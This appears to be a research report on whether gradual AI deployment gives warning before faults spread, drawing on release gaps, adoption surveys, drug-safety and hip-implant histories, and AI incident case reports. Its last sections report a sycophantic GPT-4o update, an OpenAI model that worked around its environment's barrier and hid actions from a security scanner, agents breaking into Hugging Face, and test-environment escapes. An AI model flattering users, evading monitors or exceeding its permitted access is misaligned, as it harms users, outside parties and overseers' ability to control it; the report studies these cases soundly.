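| Reasoning | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
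| Computer use | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | – |
| Computer use | OpenAI, Operator | 23 January 2025 | 93 |
| Computer use | Google, Project Mariner | 20 May 2025 | 210 |

Within six months, four developers had followed OpenAI with reasoning models. Meta was not among them, and the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 were not reasoning models. Computer use, in which a model operates a computer, spread more slowly, with Anthropic first and OpenAI following.

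The gaps depend on which releases count. Google gave Project Mariner to trusted testers 50 days after Anthropic's release, but the public could not use it until 210 days after that release. Excluding DeepSeek would lengthen the first gap for reasoning models from 69 days to 98.

These gaps limit what a single cautious developer can achieve. If OpenAI had held back reasoning models from most of its customers for six months to look for faults, those customers could have switched to any of four rivals by the end, unless the rivals had delayed too.

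Short gaps between releases do not show that the followers were herding. Developers read the same research, buy the same chips and hire each other's staff, so several may have been working on reasoning models before OpenAI released one. Even a developer that reacted may have been responding to the news that the method worked rather than to a fear of losing customers. Release dates also do not measure quality, and a follower's rough preview may not be a substitute for the leader's product. Internal records showing that a developer moved a launch forward or cut testing short because of a rival's announcement would be better evidence of herding.

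### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly. It distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the adoption and diffusion of those products. Methods can improve within months, but diffusion is limited by how quickly people, organisations and institutions change, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around many small motors, which took around 40 years.

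"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because organisations there demand reliability and regulators demand evidence. It also warns that headline figures can overstate how much people use AI. A 2024 survey found that about 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, but the same data implied that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

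If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, T is long whatever developers do, and most of the time available for gradual deployment comes from organisations being slow to change.

Firms have begun to adopt AI faster than they expected, which is the strongest evidence from 2026 against the view that organisational inertia slows adoption. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares how many businesses expected to use AI with how many did so six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use AI, and slightly more than 21 per cent did. By December 2026, according to Lichtenberg, use was 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months before. Inertia should instead make firms fall short of their plans.

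Finland's rise of 17 points in a year is also hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take decades to spread. So is the Census Bureau's finding that health care, where mistakes can be dangerous, is adopting AI faster than US business as a whole. But the survey question covers any business function, so a clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI for diagnosis, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect clinics to use AI for letters first.

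All this evidence is about how many firms use AI, but their argument is mainly about how much organisations change, and the data still support that argument. In the household survey that Allen cites, 12 per cent of US workers used generative AI daily in November 2025. They made up 29 per cent of those who used it at work at all, the same proportion as a year earlier. Use had spread to more people without becoming more frequent among users. The surveys of firms also support the argument, though most of them date from before the spring of 2026 and could miss a recent change.

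Their argument also applies when an organisation first builds AI into its work. After that, it can receive the next model as an update, without redesigning its work and sometimes without deciding to adopt the model.

### Depending on the same models

Firms that adopt AI years apart can fail on the same day if they depend on the same model. Suppose one insurer began using a developer's model in 2023 and another in 2026. If the developer releases a faulty update, both are exposed at once, and the first insurer's three extra years of use give the second no warning. For this kind of fault, the relevant T is the time the update takes to reach customers.

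Most firms depend on a few suppliers. Carollo and colleagues say a handful of companies dominate US model development. Few firms use openly available models, which they can run themselves, and fewer than 6 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data use the platforms associated with these models. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, published a summary of the survey by Baslandze and colleagues which says that most US adopters rent the technology from upstream providers. In Germany, Czarnitzki and colleagues found that the share of AI-using firms that buy their AI from others rose from 60 per cent in 2019 to 70 per cent in 2023, while the share developing their own stayed around 15 per cent.

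This concentration makes it more likely that a fault will hit many firms at once. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and any given model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault each year. If every firm used a different model, about 100 would be hit each year, and almost never fewer than 70 or more than 130. If they all used the same model, the average would still be 100, but all 1,000 would be hit in about one year out of ten and none in the other nine. With four models of equal market share, there is a 34 per cent chance each year that at least 250 firms are hit together.

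Sharing a model also helps gradual deployment, because what early adopters learn applies directly to later adopters of the same system. If every firm had its own model, a fault found at one would reveal much less about the others. This helps only with faults that were in the model from the start. When an update introduces a fault, sharing a model leaves no time for warnings, though firms that use the model through an API can often regain some time by keeping the old version until the developer retires it.

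### Different models, same mistakes

Using a different developer's model protects a firm only if that model fails in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

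Models from the same developer or with the same design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors when their developers and designs both differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right.

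This weakens the common safeguard of a firm having one model check another's work. Suppose each of two models gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent and fell at random among three wrong answers, both would give the same wrong answer to about 0.3 per cent of questions. If half of each model's errors fell on the same questions, and the models gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those, the figure would be 3 per cent. The check would then miss nine times as many mistakes.

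Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Multiple-choice tests also differ from the long tasks that firms now give AI agents, where two models can go wrong in many more ways. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a firm can escape a fault by changing supplier. When a problem appears in one developer's model, customers of other developers should test for it before assuming they are unaffected.

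## How long problems took to surface in earlier technologies, and who acted on them

Whether firms adopt slowly enough for a warning to reach them depends on how long people take to notice a problem and then act on it. Few industries keep records of either delay. Medicine is the main exception, because regulators record when each drug went on sale and when its label gained each serious warning.

### Late warnings about medicines

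Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, followed 548 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1975 and 1999. They counted safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings, the most prominent warnings on US drug labels, which the FDA can require for risks of death or serious injury. They dated the warnings by searching 26 annual editions of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a handbook of drug labels.

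Of the 548 drugs, 45 gained a boxed warning and 16 left the market. Five did both, so 56 drugs, or 10 per cent, were affected. Many of the others were still new, and after allowing for that, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a drug has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, and half of all warnings and withdrawals combined came within seven. A product adopted at the pace of a typical consumer durable would have reached 9 per cent of its eventual users after two years and 55 per cent after seven.

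Withdrawals may come sooner because the worst harms are easier to notice. Regulators may also prefer to warn about a drug rather than remove it once many patients rely on it.

The FDA objected that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). A boxed warning doesn't mean a drug does more harm than good, and 40 of the 56 drugs stayed on sale. Even so, doctors had often prescribed them for years without knowing about a serious risk.

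Later researchers counted more drugs and more kinds of event. The Hospitalist describes a study by Lasser and others that extended the count to drugs approved up to 2009. Downing and colleagues (2017) covered drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, and also counted FDA safety communications to doctors and the public. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on preliminary evidence, and includes less serious label warnings.

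| Products and approval years | Number | Share with a later safety problem | Typical lag after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1975–1999 | 548 | 10% (boxed warning or withdrawal) | Half of changes within 7 years |
| New drugs, 1975–2009 | 748 | 15% (boxed warning), 4% (withdrawal) | Half of boxed warnings after 12 years or more |
| New drugs and biologics, 2001–2010 | 222 | 32% (withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication) | Median of 4.2 years to the first |
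| Cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 52 | 69% (any safety action) | Median of 2.2 years to the first |

The lags in the table range from two years to twelve mainly because the studies measure different things. Studies that count minor warnings find more problems, and find them sooner. Only 12 per cent of the cancer drugs gained a boxed warning, and 4 per cent left the market for safety reasons. The length of the study also matters. A 12-year lag cannot be observed in a drug that has been on sale for five years, so figures for recent drugs miss the problems that take longest to appear.

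When drugs are approved faster, more of their problems may surface only after patients take them. In 1992, Congress passed a law to speed up the FDA's reviews. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports 26.7 boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 per 100 before it. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites evidence that drugs approved through accelerated pathways are 3.5 times as likely to gain a boxed warning later. Neither comparison isolates the effect of speed. Accelerated pathways are meant for serious diseases, whose treatments tend to be riskier, and the FDA may also have become better at finding problems.

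Even short lags have left many people exposed. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs that left the market between September 1997 and September 1998, and three of the five had been on sale for less than two years. Lasser and colleagues suggest that companies rush new drugs to market partly to shape doctors' habits before competitors arrive. They also note that companies often fail to do the follow-up studies the FDA requires when a safety question arises before approval.

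One recommendation to doctors was to avoid a new drug when an older one works about as well. Following it protects a doctor's own patients, but if every doctor did so, nobody would take the new drug and its risks would stay unknown.

### From first reports to action

A warning is added to a drug's label some time after someone first suspects a problem, so the lags above include part of the time taken to respond as well as the time taken to detect the problem. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors and others report fewer than 10 per cent of harmful drug reactions to the FDA's voluntary system, which slows detection. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and the FDA needs five reports to become suspicious. About 50,000 patients would have to take the drug first if people reported every case, and about 500,000 if they reported one in ten.

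Knowledge about one drug also has to reach the users of similar drugs. In the handbook's 1993 edition, six blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors gained a boxed warning that they were unsafe in pregnancy. The warning came 11.7 years after approval for captopril, the oldest of the six, and 1.5 years after approval for benazepril, the newest. The hazard was the same, and benazepril's lag was short mostly because doctors had already learned about it from the older drugs. An average over individual products therefore understates how long the first product of its kind can go without a warning.

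Suddenly stopping beta-blockers, another group of heart drugs, can worsen heart disease. Timolol's label gained a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol's in 1985 and atenolol's in 1987. Three other beta-blockers still had no such warning when Lasser and colleagues checked. They recommended that the FDA review the labels of all drugs in a class after any serious finding about one of them.

Five of the 16 withdrawn drugs had gained a boxed warning first, which gives a rough measure of how long the final step took.

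| Drug and main use | Years from approval to boxed warning | Years from approval to withdrawal | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troglitazone, diabetes | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Encainide, irregular heartbeat | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Cisapride, acid reflux | 3.4 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Terfenadine, allergies | 8.7 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| Astemizole, allergies | 4.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 |

To the extent that doctors responded to the warning by prescribing the drug less often or more carefully, the last column overstates the delay in response. But the warning eventually proved inadequate for all five drugs. The other 11 left the market without first receiving a new boxed warning, six of them within a year of approval.

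### Slow and fast discoveries

Famous failures are a poor guide to typical lags, because people remember disasters and forget the faults that someone caught early. Terfenadine had the longest lag of the 16 withdrawn drugs and temafloxacin had one of the two shortest, so they are included here to show the range. Metal hip implants are not on that list. They are a well-known failure, but records exist of both their use and their faults.

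Temafloxacin, an antibiotic, was approved on 30 January 1992 and withdrawn about four months later. Some patients' red blood cells broke down, and others suffered kidney failure or dangerously low blood sugar. People take an antibiotic for days or weeks, so doctors could probably link these sudden illnesses to the drug. A product that spreads as fast as a consumer durable reaches about 1 per cent of its eventual users in four months, though a heavily promoted drug may reach more.

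The FDA approved the allergy drug terfenadine in 1985. It relieved allergies for most people without trouble, but it could dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm when combined with certain other medicines, including the antifungal drug ketoconazole. Ketoconazole's entry in the handbook carried a boxed warning about the combination in 1993, and terfenadine's own entry followed in 1994. Terfenadine stayed on sale until 1998. By then patients had an alternative in fexofenadine, a related drug without this danger, which the FDA had approved in 1996.

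In metal-on-metal hip replacements, both the ball and the socket are metal, and as they rub together they shed particles that can destroy the surrounding tissue. Surgeons used this type in about 35 per cent of US hip replacements in 2005 and 2006. One model, DePuy's ASR, went on sale outside the United States in 2003. By 2007, Australia's national joint registry, which records nearly every such operation in the country, had found that surgeons had to replace the ASR unusually often. DePuy stopped selling it in Australia in late 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000.

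The detection lag was therefore about four years and the response lag about three. If surgeons everywhere had stopped using the ASR in 2007, many patients would have avoided it and could have received a different hip implant. Patients who already had an ASR could replace it only through a second operation.

### Why early users can miss a problem

Early users may differ from later ones. The FDA approved cisapride for adults with nighttime acid reflux, but many pediatricians then prescribed it to infants, and Lasser and colleagues cite reports that 24 of those infants died. Years of safe use by adults would have been little help in judging the risk to infants. Early users may also be more skilled. The surgeons who first try a new implant are often specialists, and some helped design it, so their results may be better than a typical hospital can expect.

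Some harms become visible only after years of use. A metal hip implant can work well for its first two years while metal particles accumulate, so faster adoption during those years exposes more patients to the fault but does little to reveal it.

Other harms depend on how many people use the technology. In the 1980s, large investors took up portfolio insurance, a rule for selling stock futures as share prices fall. A single fund could follow the rule without moving the market, but by October 1987, funds holding tens of billions of dollars were following it. When prices began to drop, their sales pushed prices down further, and the rule then required more sales. US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October, though economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed.

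Drug interactions such as terfenadine's fall in between, because one patient is enough to show the harm but few early users meet the conditions for it. If 5 per cent of people take each of two drugs, and taking one doesn't affect the chance of taking the other, 0.25 per cent take both. If use of each drug then rises fourfold, to 20 per cent, the share of people taking the dangerous combination rises sixteenfold, to 4 per cent.

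A harm can also go unnoticed among very many users if it looks like something that would have happened anyway. Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart patients to suppress irregular heartbeats. When such a patient died, the obvious explanation was heart disease. It took a trial comparing treated patients with similar patients on a placebo to show that the drugs increased deaths. Gradual deployment can provide such a comparison if the developer randomly chooses who gets the system first and then tracks both groups, but not if the first users are volunteers and nobody tracks the rest.

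### Ferries and airliners

Detecting a problem protects later adopters only if they act on it. Greve (2011), in *Fast and Expensive*, studied this with fast ferries, which turned out worse than their buyers had hoped. Enthusiasts had expected them to push conventional ferries to the margins of the industry. Greve found that firms imitated other firms' decisions to adopt fast ferries, but avoided the ferries once those firms began using them or abandoned them.

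A firm that orders a ship waits a long time for delivery, and until then its rivals can see only that it has placed an order. Like the people in the cascade models, they see choices but not results. Greve's finding suggests that firms imitate each other most during this wait, and that evidence from use can reverse the imitation. If so, the dangerous period lasts from the first order until the first honest report of how the ship performs.

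*How to Tell the Age of an Innovation* (Greve, Naumovska and Gaba, 2021) reports that orders for fast ferries rose sharply until the mid-to-late 1990s and then levelled off. Many companies sold their new ships after expensive technical problems. As news of the problems leaked out, other operators reconsidered whether the ships suited their routes, though some still bought them. Adoption slowed because firms became more selective, which is what gradual deployment is supposed to achieve.

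Fuel prices were also a shock shared by all operators. Cruise & Ferry's *Plenty of reasons for optimism in the fast-ferry market* attributes the end of one well-known service to them. The ferry company that ran it, Stena Line, had seen its fuel costs rise by 600 per cent since it introduced its first such ship in 1996. Expensive fuel alone would not make a firm copy a rival's order for a ship but avoid the same ship once the rival was sailing it. It could still explain part of the change if many ships entered service just as fuel became more expensive.

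Airlines paid less attention to bad news about the DC-10, a wide-bodied airliner that entered service in 1971. Within a year, a badly designed cargo door blew out in flight and forced an emergency landing. Two years later, the door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 failed too, and all 346 people on board died. The first accident had revealed the fault early, while few DC-10s were flying, but the repairs that followed were inadequate.

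*The Thin Red Line of Success*, Greve's INSEAD Knowledge summary of his research with Marc-David Seidel, reports that two major crashes and a temporary grounding did little to reduce airlines' preference for the DC-10. The DC-10 outsold the very similar Lockheed L-1011 by about 250 aircraft. Greve attributes this largely to imitation. Airlines assumed that rivals had good information about the models they chose, and copied their decisions both to buy a model and to drop one.

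The airlines may have had better reasons than that, because component problems had delayed the L-1011 by a year, leaving less choice for airlines that wanted a new wide-bodied jet quickly. Greve and colleagues say the delay also gave the DC-10's manufacturer time to repair its faults. An old accident is a weak argument against buying an aircraft once the manufacturer has fixed the door. But when the passengers died in 1974, the fault was already known and nobody had properly fixed it.

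Waiting can also put firms at a disadvantage. Greve and colleagues describe how shipping firms were unsure of the value of very large container ships and double-hulled oil tankers, and adopted them slowly. Both innovations later proved valuable, and the slow adoption gave early buyers such as Maersk a sizeable advantage. Taken together with the fast ferries, these cases give managers no simple rule about whether to wait.

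### Imitation and abandonment

Firms that adopt a technology because others did may also be quicker to abandon it. Rao, Greve and Davis (2001), in *Fool's Gold*, found that Wall Street analysts were more likely to begin covering a company if other analysts had recently done so. Analysts who followed their peers in this way tended to overestimate the company's profits and were more likely to drop it later.

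Abandonment can also spread by imitation, so a few exits can set off many more. In *Jumping Ship*, Greve (1995) examined radio stations that gave up a music format. He argued that when managers are very uncertain how a strategy and its alternatives will perform, they look to other organisations for clues about what to do.

Both cases involve choices that people can undo fairly easily. An analyst can stop writing about a company, and a radio station can change its music without rebuilding its transmitter. When a choice is that easy to undo, a herd can break up before it does much damage, as the growers of hybrid corn in New Mexico did. But firms may also drop a sound technology because others have, without learning why the first one left.

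### Drug developers and rivals' failed trials

The best evidence on how firms respond to a competitor's failure comes from drug development. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug against one disease. All were in phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger examined what each firm did in the six months after a competitor announced it had stopped a project.

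When a competitor's drug fails, a firm developing a drug for the same disease has one fewer rival. But if the two drugs act on the body in the same way, the firm's own drug is also more likely to fail.

| What the failed project shared with the firm's own | Change in the rate at which firms stopped their own project |
|---|---|
| Disease and biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Mechanism only | Up 17% |
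| Disease only | No significant change |

Firms therefore treated a close rival's failure as a warning, even though it also left them with less competition. They also responded quickly. All of the extra exits after the closest kind of failure came within six months.

An average project had a 1.2 per cent chance of ending in any given quarter. Doubling that rate for two quarters raises the chance that it ends within six months from about 2.4 to 5 per cent, so about 95 projects in 100 continued despite the news. Firms may have considered the news and still continued, because two drugs with the same mechanism can differ in their chemistry, and small differences can change how well they work or what side effects they have.

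Projects that share a mechanism might also fail at about the same time because the mechanism doesn't work, even if neither firm learns from the other. Krieger tested for this in several ways and found, for example, that firms became more likely to stop a project only after a competitor's announcement, not in the nine months before it. Some firms said they were responding to a competitor's result. In 2018, after Incyte's cancer drug epacodastat failed, NewLink Genetics cited the failure when it stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another such drug, which it had acquired in a deal worth $1.25 billion.

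Krieger found that firms with projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, did not respond to competitors' failures in phase II. These firms had more evidence of their own, and ignoring the failures is reasonable if a firm's later trials are more informative than a rival's earlier ones. But the firms may also have trusted their own evidence too much, as the laboratory players did, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. By phase III, a firm has also spent far more and has more to lose by stopping.

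Firms' responses to a failure also depended on how many competitors were using the same mechanism. When a drug with that mechanism failed against a different disease, the rate of stopping rose by 88 per cent among projects with few remaining competitors using it, but by only 16 per cent among those with many. Krieger suggests that firms with many such competitors may wait for more results, or take comfort from the fact that others are continuing. Having many competitors did not noticeably weaken the response to the most closely related failures, in which the drug had targeted the same disease.

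In markets with few competitors, firms became more likely to continue developing their drugs when a competitor's drug for the same disease failed, if that drug worked by a different mechanism. The potential reward had grown, and the science behind their own drugs had not changed.

Krieger estimates that without learning from competitors, firms would have run phase II trials for an additional 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7 per cent, at a cost of more than two billion dollars. The firms had a strong financial reason to learn from competitors, because a drug that fails its trials earns nothing. An adopter of a technology that mainly harms other people has less to gain from a rival's bad experience, and none of these studies tests whether it would learn from that experience.

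### What firms gain by hiding failure

Drug developers also learn from each other because failures in their industry are unusually visible. They must register trials in public databases, and commercial services track which projects have stopped. But Krieger found that announcements of stopped projects vary greatly in detail. Firms need not publish their full findings, and those that do may take years. Some projects become what he calls zombies, which companies neither advance nor officially end. Competitors cannot tell whether the drug was unsafe, the drug didn't work, or the project ran out of money.

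Investors' reactions give companies one reason to say little about failures. When Eli Lilly announced in 2016 that an Alzheimer's drug had failed in a late-stage trial, its share price fell by 10.5 per cent in a day. A company can't usually hide the failure of such an important trial, but it may be able to present the failure of a smaller trial as a change of priorities.

Business relationships can also discourage people from reporting problems. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) described how stock analysts often dropped a failing company from their coverage without comment instead of advising clients to sell. They feared that a "Sell" recommendation would mean losing access to the managers they relied on for information. The investment banks that employed them had long tolerated this because the banks wanted business from the same companies. Investors who noticed that coverage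 had stopped would learn less than if the analyst had explained why.

The effect on competitors is harder to predict. A firm that conceals a failed approach may leave its rivals to waste money on the same one. But if it has another product in the same market, it may prefer that they hear of the failure and give up, since one of them might make the approach work. A failed adopter has clearer reasons to stay silent. If a bank's new software has made costly errors, warning other banks brings it no revenue, exposes it to lawsuits and may save its competitors from the same mistake.

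Hidden failures make later adopters too confident, as in Frick and Ishii's model. Hospitals sent Australia's joint registry a record of each operation, including those to replace a failed implant, so the registry could compare DePuy's ASR hip implant with its competitors without relying on manufacturers to disclose failures.

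## Case reports from AI deployment

Most of what outsiders know about a failed AI release comes from its developer. The table covers four release decisions, from an update that reached all users within a day to a model that never reached a customer.

| Case | First use | Who had access | When the developer recognised the problem | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 24–25 April 2025 | ChatGPT users generally | 27 April 2025 | Withdrew the update on 28–29 April |
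| Long-running model (OpenAI) | Date not published | A limited group inside OpenAI | Date not published | Paused access, then restored it several weeks before 20 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | About 50 partner organisations by late May | Before release | Released a same-class model with extra safeguards on 9 June |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | None (planned for October 2026) | No customers | By 28 September 2026 | Shelved the release |

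### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, and OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since the previous May. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one of them went wrong. The company began the rollout on a Thursday and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff were sure something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday (The Decoder, 2025).

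Detection therefore took about three days and the response one or two more, which is much faster than for drugs or hip implants. But the rollout took only a day, so the timing condition still failed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not say how many of them used the new version before it was withdrawn, so 500 million is a rough upper limit.

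The quick rollback limited most people's exposure to a few days, but it could not undo anything they had done on the model's advice. VentureBeat (2025) noted that there were widespread reports before the rollback of the model endorsing delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, and they liked it. The training changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same ratings. So a trial with ten times as many people would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The premise that problems show up among early adopters failed here because the early users encountered the fault and rated it as an improvement.

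The useful warning came from a few expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The company had no pre-release test for flattery, although its specification for model behaviour discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

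OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when trial results look good, and to consider an extra test phase for volunteers. Volunteers know they are testing the model, so they may report problems that thumbs-up ratings don't show, though they are less representative of users than a random sample. The company also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance, which made it harder for users to connect a strange conversation with a change in the model.

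Anthropic and xAI had released new models in February, and Meta had done so earlier in April. OpenAI attributed the launch to the good trial results and did not mention these rivals, so the case provides no direct evidence of herding.

### Failures inside the company

The long-running model in OpenAI's July 2026 report had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points. Earlier models generally stopped when they ran into the restrictions of their test environment, but this one often kept looking for a way around them.

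In one case, the model was instructed to post a result only on the company's internal chat, but the task's public documentation told participants to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that should have stopped it, then followed the documentation. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised its actions from a security scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step could look acceptable even though no one would have approved the whole sequence.

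OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that watches the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. To check the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

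That check is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because its situations came from the kind of failures that had prompted the new safeguards. The several weeks of renewed use without a serious circumvention are better evidence, though they involved a small group of users.

Of these cases, this one best supports gradual deployment. OpenAI controlled who could use the model, so it could make T as long as it chose, and no customer was exposed while staff worked on the problem. Part of the damage was still permanent, because withdrawing a model from staff does not retract information it has already published. Staff quickly closed the public post, but other people had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries in the same contest cited its method. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six when an outside company tested it on the task.

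OpenAI did not say what competitors were doing or whether they affected its decisions. Anthropic launched a new flagship model on 9 June, about a month before the report appeared, and OpenAI's model was still in limited internal use in July.

### Two months of restricted access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The model was good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted software makers to find and fix those flaws before attackers had similar tools. Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

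Staged access usually lets early users look for faults in the new product. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes early users who instead used the product to look for faults in other software. It says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

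Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a broader count of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

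Detecting software flaws had become easy, so nearly all the remaining delay was in responding to them. The response time depended on who had to do the work. Companies used a publicly available Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code.

The number of patches is low partly because the count was early. Software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. For a flaw reported on the day Glasswing began, that period ended on 6 July. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began.

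Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly Anthropic went from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly. The interval was even shorter than Axios suggests. Anthropic still wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards, and it launched Claude Fable 5 eighteen days later.

Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. The public received Fable 5, which has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Glasswing participants received Mythos 5. If the safeguards hold, the public can use the model without access to its most dangerous skills, which reduces the need to patch every flaw before release.

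The evidence for the safeguards came mainly from tests outside Glasswing. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying, for a reward, to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and had found none. Specialist testing firms found none either. But attackers would search much longer after a public release than in any test before it. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of effort, the outsiders' result is still compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled attackers working for an hour each would find about three.

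In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the restriction withheld much. He rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic asks readers to trust figures whose details it will not release. Anthropic's reason is that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear gain in finding them. If so, the restriction did keep attackers from getting a model that was better at exploiting flaws, and the partners could have done some of their searching with models already on sale.

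It's unclear whether rivals waited. OpenAI staggered access to GPT-5.6 in June, but the US government had asked it to, so this is weak evidence of what the company would have done unprompted. In August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. The two companies use different tests, so the models may not be equivalent, but five months is within the range of the gaps between developers for reasoning models and computer use. Anthropic had forecast that many companies would soon have such models, so it was trying to give defenders a head start.

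### Harm before anyone adopts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined in, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. The test involved no product or customer, but it harmed another company that had not agreed to take part.

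The timing condition does not cover such a case, because D and T both start with first use. An argument about early and late adopters does not apply to damage done before anyone has adopted the system. A developer can still be gradual about what it trains, how it isolates tests and how many agents it runs at once, but those precautions protect outsiders only if the developer takes them before release.

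*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company also extended its monitoring. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic saw no need to pause. On a fixed budget, OpenAI's overhead of about 20 per cent leaves about 17 per cent less computing for the monitored work. Unlike a pause, which delays a developer once, this overhead puts it a little further behind every month if its rivals don't do the same monitoring.

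OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after another escape. The first rival took 69 days to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model, so an 11-day pause would use up about a sixth of a lead that long. A leader could probably pause for 11 days and stay ahead, but few of the problems with drugs or implants would have surfaced in that time.

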